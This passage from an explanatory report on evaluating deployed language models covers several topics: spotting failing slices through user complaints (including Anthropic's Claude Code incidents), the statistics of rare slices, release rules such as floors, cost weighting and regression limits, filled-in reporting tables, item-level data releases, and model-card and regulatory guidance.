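Users noticed the problem early in each of these incidents, and Anthropic says that users' reports and reproducible examples made the April fixes possible. Complaints are a good way to discover a slice but a poor way to measure it, because the people who complain are not a random sample. A workshop participant quoted by Rao and colleagues expected most users to ignore automatic surveys and only the unhappy ones to answer.

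The errors that matter most may produce few complaints. A customer who gets a fluent but wrong answer about a refund deadline has no reason to press the thumbs-down button. Complaints can also rise for reasons unrelated to quality, such as a news story or a more visible button.

The retailer can correct for some of this by comparing each slice's complaints per conversation with its past rate. It should also attach the logged conditions to each complaint. In 2025, Anthropic had no clear way to link reports to its recent changes, and when complaints jumped on August 29, it did not immediately connect them with that day's change to its traffic. The Codex team rebuilt its feedback command so engineers could trace a report to the exact hardware that produced the answer.

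Dismissing complaints because the averages look normal is risky. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic's early statements had implied that users were largely to blame, and that some customers had cancelled by the time it published its findings. Customers can also gather their own evidence. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an outside audit in which Stella Laurenzo examined 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude Code had shifted from studying the code first towards editing it straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in the audit, but the symptoms fit the three causes.

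### How long a rare slice takes

A slice with 0.1 percent of the retailer's traffic gets ten messages a week. Even if the team marked every message, the same kind of alert would need about three weeks to have an 80 percent chance of catching a fall from 95 to 75 percent. A fall from 95 to 90 percent would take more than 300 messages, or over half a year. For comparison, the idle-session bug in Claude Code lasted 15 days and the length limit lasted four.

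The correct answer may also arrive late. An investigation can take weeks to establish whether a message was a fraud report, and Rao and colleagues list delayed, costly or missing correct answers among the main barriers to monitoring. In medicine, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes detecting a gradual decline in performance within patient subgroups from limited data as an open problem.

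Grouping similar requests lets data accumulate faster. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* suggests this for scarce interactions, but warns that grouping treats everything in a group as equivalent, the same assumption that hid the fraud reports among the refunds.

When the team already knows about a rare condition, sending test messages is quicker than waiting for it to occur in live traffic. The retailer can leave 60 invented fraud conversations open and idle for a day, resume them through the live system and have the results the next morning.

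## Setting release rules and reporting results

The retailer now has to turn its slice scores into a decision. Suppose model A already answers its customers and model B might replace it. On the 1,000 benchmark messages, model B gets 32 right that model A got wrong, and 38 wrong that model A got right. Five possible rules lead to these decisions:

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
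| Pick the higher average | 95.6% | 95.0% | Keep A |
| Pick the higher worst-slice score | 40% | 95% | Switch to B |
| Pick the lower cost of errors | $12,464 | $1,285 | Switch to B |
| Require 90% on fraud, allowing for chance | 22% to 61% | 76% to 99% | Approve neither yet |
| Let at most 20 messages go from right to wrong | (in use now) | 38 | Keep A |

The team should choose its release rule before it sees the results, because otherwise anyone who prefers one of the models can find a rule that favors it.

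### A floor for each critical slice

A floor, or minimum score, for fraud prevents correct answers about opening hours from making up for mishandled fraud reports. The head of fraud can also set and defend the floor without knowing anything about the other slices.

It is easy to choose a floor that sounds strict but allows many failures. If the retailer gets 500 fraud reports a week, a 90 percent floor allows 50 of them to be mishandled. A better starting point is how often staff handle such reports correctly today.

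A floor cannot rank the models that pass it, since 91 percent and 99 percent count the same. Adding floors also makes it harder for a good model to pass them all. If it has an 80 percent chance of passing each of four floors, and the results are independent, it has only a 41 percent chance of passing all four, so it makes sense to reserve floors for the few slices where failure is unacceptable. The team does not need to correct for the number of floors, as it would when searching many slices for weaknesses, because a model that is bad at fraud must still pass the fraud floor however many others there are.

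### Why the floor applies to the lower end of the interval

Suppose the retailer requires a score of at least 90 percent on its 20 fraud reports, which means at least 18 right answers. A model that gets only 85 percent of such reports right on average would have a 40 percent chance of passing. If developers submitted three such models, each tested on 20 fresh reports, the chance that at least one would pass would be 79 percent.

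The team should instead compare the floor with the slice's confidence interval. The model passes if the whole interval is above the floor and fails if the whole interval is below it. If the floor is inside the interval, the result is inconclusive. Model A therefore fails on fraud, and model B needs a test with more fraud reports.

This puts the burden of proof on the new model, which is reasonable when a mistake could cost a customer a lot of money. The price is that a small test will hold back many good models. A model needs 35 right answers out of 35 to pass a 90 percent floor this way. (The 29 given earlier came from a slightly looser standard, a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing a model instead of about 2.5.)

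For ordinary slices, the team could reverse the burden and block a model only when the whole interval is below the floor.

### The worst-slice score

Judging each model by its lowest slice score doesn't require setting floors or costs, and it prevents a developer from sacrificing one group of customers to please the rest. By this rule, model B wins here, with a lowest score of 95 percent against 40 percent.

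The worst slice score depends on how many slices there are. Suppose a model has a 95 percent chance of answering each item correctly, and each slice has 20 items. Its worst score will typically be 90 percent if there are four slices and 80 percent if there are 50. Two models' worst scores are comparable only if the models were tested on the same items, divided into the same slices.

The rule also doesn't account for how harmful each failure is. If one model scores 85 percent on gift cards and 99 percent on fraud, and another scores 90 percent on both, the rule picks the second, though few retailers would make that choice.

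### Weighting errors by cost

Suppose an error costs the retailer $1 on a general question, $5 on an order, $50 on a refund and $1,000 on a fraud report. The total for each model is the number of errors on each slice multiplied by the cost of one:

| Kind of request | Cost of an error | Model A errors | Model A cost | Model B errors | Model B cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General questions | $1 | 14 | $14 | 35 | $35 |
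| Orders | $5 | 10 | $50 | 10 | $50 |
| Refunds | $50 | 8 | $400 | 4 | $200 |
| Fraud reports | $1,000 | 12 | $12,000 | 1 | $1,000 |
| Per 1,000 messages | | 44 | $12,464 | 50 | $1,285 |

Model A makes fewer mistakes but costs nearly ten times as much. If fraud makes up 5 percent of messages, as in the live mix described earlier, the costs rise to about $30,450 and $2,780.

The $1,000 cost of a fraud error is a guess, so the team should check how much the choice of model depends on it. If a fraud error costs *c* dollars, model A costs 464 + 12*c* dollars and model B costs 285 + *c*. Model B is cheaper even when *c* is zero, so no fraud cost would change the choice. Model B saves $200 by handling refunds better and loses only $21 more than model A on general questions.

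The fraud cost affects the choice only if refund errors are cheap too. If a refund error costs *r* dollars, a fraud error *c* dollars and a general error still $1, model B is cheaper when 4*r* + 11*c* is more than 21. If refund errors also cost $1, model B becomes cheaper once a fraud error costs more than about $1.55, as in the first comparison of the two models. Once refund errors cost more than $5.25, model B is cheaper whatever a fraud error costs. At the original refund and fraud costs, a general error would have to cost more than $533 before model A became the better choice, so the retailer doesn't need to agree on exact figures.

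A cost total uses every slice and ranks all the candidates, but very few items can account for most of it. One missed fraud report accounts for $1,000 of model B's $1,285. If we allow only for uncertainty about fraud, model B's cost is between about $460 and $5,000, and model A's is between about $8,200 and $16,100. The ranges do not overlap, so choosing model B over model A is safe, but the $1,285 figure is too uncertain to use in a budget.

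Cost weighting also lets gains on one slice offset losses on another. If a fraud error cost only $50, a model that fixed all 49 of model B's other errors could miss five more fraud reports than model B and still cost less overall. An accountant may accept that result, but a regulator or the customers concerned may not.

Finally, reporting one figure per slice treats all mistakes on the slice as equally bad. Sending a question about opening hours to the fraud team wastes a few minutes of staff time, while inventing a returns policy may lose a sale. A team with a confusion table can weight each kind of mistake by its severity.

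### A limit on regressions

A regression limit caps the number of items that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. It protects customers who rely on something that works today, and it catches losses that gains elsewhere would cancel out in the average.

A limit on newly wrong answers can also block an obvious improvement. Model A gets 686 general questions right and model B gets 665, so switching to model B must turn at least 21 right answers into wrong ones. A limit of 20 would therefore rule out model B, however well it did on fraud. Yet switching costs $160 on the 38 messages that only model B gets wrong and saves $11,339 on the 32 that only model B gets right.

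A limit of zero is even worse, because answers that change between runs will usually be enough to exceed it. The rule makes more sense if it limits only losses that repeated runs confirm, and only on slices where a loss would be serious. The team can review the other losses without letting them block a release. Since the rule only compares a new version with the old one, it cannot show whether either is good enough.

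### Using the rules together

A company that can deploy only one model needs one number to choose by, but that number need not be the plain average. The retailer could apply its floors first, then choose the model with the lowest expected cost among those that pass, and review the reliable losses before the release. Expected cost is also an average, but its weights are chosen openly rather than set by the mix of test items.

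Sometimes no model passes. The retailer could then use model B for general questions, orders and refunds, send fraud reports to staff, and collect the 200 or so reports it needs for a proper test. This works only if the router recognises fraud reports. The router tested earlier sent 9 of 20 to the right route, so the retailer would have to fix the router first.

Floors also give developers a target. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other groups signed, points out that evaluation frameworks often become targets for optimisation. This is useful if developers meet a fraud floor by making the model better at recognising fraud, but not if they tune it to the particular reports in the test or make it treat every message about a card as fraud. A floor on the fraud look-alikes guards against labelling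 too many messages as fraud. To guard against tuning to the test, the team can keep some reports away from developers and regularly replace part of the set. A model that gets 19 of 20 old reports right but only 70 of 100 new ones has probably been tuned to the old ones.

### A filled-in report

A report should give readers who disagree with the decision enough information to work out a different one. The report below is for the running example, with a second floor of 85 percent on refunds. Brackets show 95 percent intervals.

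| Slice | Floor | Model A correct | Model B correct | Newly right with B | Newly wrong with B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General questions | none | 686 of 700 (96.7–98.8%) | 665 of 700 (93.1–96.4%) | 9 | 30 |
| Orders | none | 190 of 200 (91.0–97.3%) | 190 of 200 (91.0–97.3%) | 6 | 6 |
| Refunds | 85% | 72 of 80 (81.5–94.8%) | 76 of 80 (87.8–98.0%) | 6 | 2 |
| Fraud reports | 90% | 8 of 20 (21.9–61.3%) | 19 of 20 (76.4–99.1%) | 11 | 0 |
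| All messages | none | 956 of 1,000 (94.1–96.7%) | 950 of 1,000 (93.5–96.2%) | 32 | 38 |

| Detail | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Slice definitions | Fixed on November 2, 2026, before the first run; full list attached |
| Runs per message | One for each model, so some of the 70 changes are probably noise |
| Marking | Staff marked every answer without knowing which model wrote it |
| Weighting | Benchmark shares above; with live shares, A scores 93.9% and B scores 95.0% |
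| Cost of errors per 1,000 messages | A $12,464, B $1,285, at $1, $5, $50 and $1,000 per error |
| Slices left untested | Long conversations (4% of live traffic) and resumed conversations (6%) |
| Decision | B passes on refunds and is undecided on fraud; A fails on fraud and is undecided on refunds. Staff handle fraud until the team has tested B on 200 reports |

The counts matter more than the percentages because readers can use them to recompute the intervals or weight the errors differently. The last two columns show differences that equal totals can hide. In the orders row, both models get 190 orders right, but 12 customers would see a different result.

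A reader who sees only the 95.0 percent score can't tell how much the untested slices could affect model B's overall accuracy. Those slices may make up 10 percent of live traffic. If model B is right 95 percent of the time on everything else, its overall live accuracy could be anywhere from 85.5 to 95.5 percent, depending on how it handles the untested conversations.

Reporting results on many slices makes it easier to mislead readers by choosing which ones to publish. If a vendor compares its model with an equally good one on 24 slices, its model will score higher on about half of them by chance. The vendor can then publish about a dozen accurate results that all favor its model. An aggregate score is harder to abuse this way, though a vendor can still choose which benchmark to quote. The dated slice list protects against selective reporting only if the report gives a result for every slice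 on it, including the uninteresting and unfavorable ones.

### Publishing the results for every item

Even an honest report shows only the slices its writers chose. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, argues that evaluators should by default publish item-level data alongside their totals, wherever law and ethics allow. This data consists of each item, the test conditions, the model's response and its mark. Evaluators already produce it but usually discard it once they have the average. With it, outsiders could check the marking, look for faulty questions, and see how a model handles cases like their own.

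To show that this is practical, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. In one example, they examined about 1,000 puzzles meant to test basic deduction. A typical puzzle says that wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped the puzzles by which models got them right, and the groups matched the answers. All 240 puzzles with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. So the scores partly reflected which animal a model tended to name. Hardly anyone would think to break down the scores by correct answer, and the average doesn't show that the answer matters.

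A table of scores by subject could easily miss differences among the questions within each subject. On MMLU-Pro, the four main patterns in the models' results seemed to follow kinds of reasoning, such as multi-step calculation or applying ideas to a case, more than school subjects. Questions within physics or psychology differed considerably from one another. The names of the patterns are tentative because GPT-5 drafted the descriptions and the researchers revised them.

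#### Leaks, privacy and cost

Publishing test items makes them more likely to end up in training data, and a high score may then show only that the model has seen the answers. But *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that secrecy also makes leaks harder to detect, and that a public record of the items would help developers filter them out. It suggests three safeguards: withholding some items for later tests, giving access only to registered researchers who accept conditions, and releasing items after a fixed delay. It acknowledges that nobody has yet established how well these work. The filtering argument also assumes that developers want to filter out the items, and a developer under pressure to reach a minimum score may not.

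Privacy is a harder problem. The retailer cannot publish a customer's report of a stolen card, and the researchers acknowledge that registering users does not remove legal restrictions on data.

Cost is a weaker objection, at least for a single release. The responses already exist, so most of the work is converting, checking and uploading them. Maintaining a shared archive for years costs more, and the researchers say it will need sustained funding.

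The retailer could avoid much of the trouble with a partial release that gives an anonymous number for each message, its slice labels and each model's mark, but not the text. Readers could then recompute the score for every slice, combine slices, and count gains and losses. They could not check the marking or look for slices that nobody had labelled, but they would learn far more than from a single average, and no test item would leak. The labels would need some care because a very rare combination might identify a customer.

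### Model cards and official texts

Reporting results by group became a recognised practice for machine-learning models in 2019, when *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, proposed short documents called model cards. A card states what a model is for and gives its results separately for relevant groups of people, combinations of groups, and conditions such as the camera or lighting. The paper includes example cards for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments.

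The large laboratories now publish much longer system cards that break down some results. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 gives safety results by category of prohibited content and scores by language on a multiple-choice test. These breakdowns help a buyer worried about harmful content or poor performance in Bengali, but they don't measure how the model handles a retailer's refunds.

Official rules and guidance are strictest for systems that can seriously affect people's lives. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to have technical documentation that gives the expected overall accuracy and the accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom the system will be used. A shop's customer-service assistant would not normally count as high-risk. In a January 2025 draft, the US Food and Drug Administration advises makers of AI-enabled medical devices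 to report results with confidence intervals for subgroups such as sex, age and ethnicity, and to consider differences between clinical sites and equipment.

Guidance on language models is looser. NAAIMES advises evaluators to check whether the ability they are testing has components and, if so, to measure them separately. It also notes that a hiring tool might need high recall or high precision, depending on the employer's aims. But it does not cover how to interpret results, so it gives no guidance on floors. NIST's draft benchmark guidance is voluntary, and one of its three parts covers analysing and reporting results.

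In response to that draft, NFHA asked NIST to recommend breaking results down by protected group, such as race, sex or disability, for systems used in areas such as housing, lending and employment. It also asked for advice on what an organisation should do when an evaluation uncovers harm, which is what a release rule sets out. When NFHA tried the draft guidance on models that recommend homes to buyers, people reading the raw results found invented content and broken prompts that the automatic scoring had missed.

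*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a separate NIST draft by Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), sets out what a developer should publish about a model. In its default template, confidence intervals and results broken down by group or condition are optional. General evaluation results are recommended, as are limits that testing has revealed and that users would not expect, which would cover model A's 40 percent on fraud. But a developer can leave even a recommended field empty and still conform, so a document could meet the standard without reporting slice scores, confidence intervals or known weaknesses.

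Anyone may write a stricter version of the template, called a profile, which can make optional fields compulsory for a particular industry or use. A group of retailers could write a profile that requires counts and intervals for refunds, fraud and each language they serve, and then buy only from vendors that meet it.

However, Amironesei and Dunietz's template covers models and datasets, but not whole systems built from several components. The retailer would therefore have to document its router and handlers itself. Another NIST draft may help with the testing. It offers a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own evaluations, according to the American standards body ANSI (2026).
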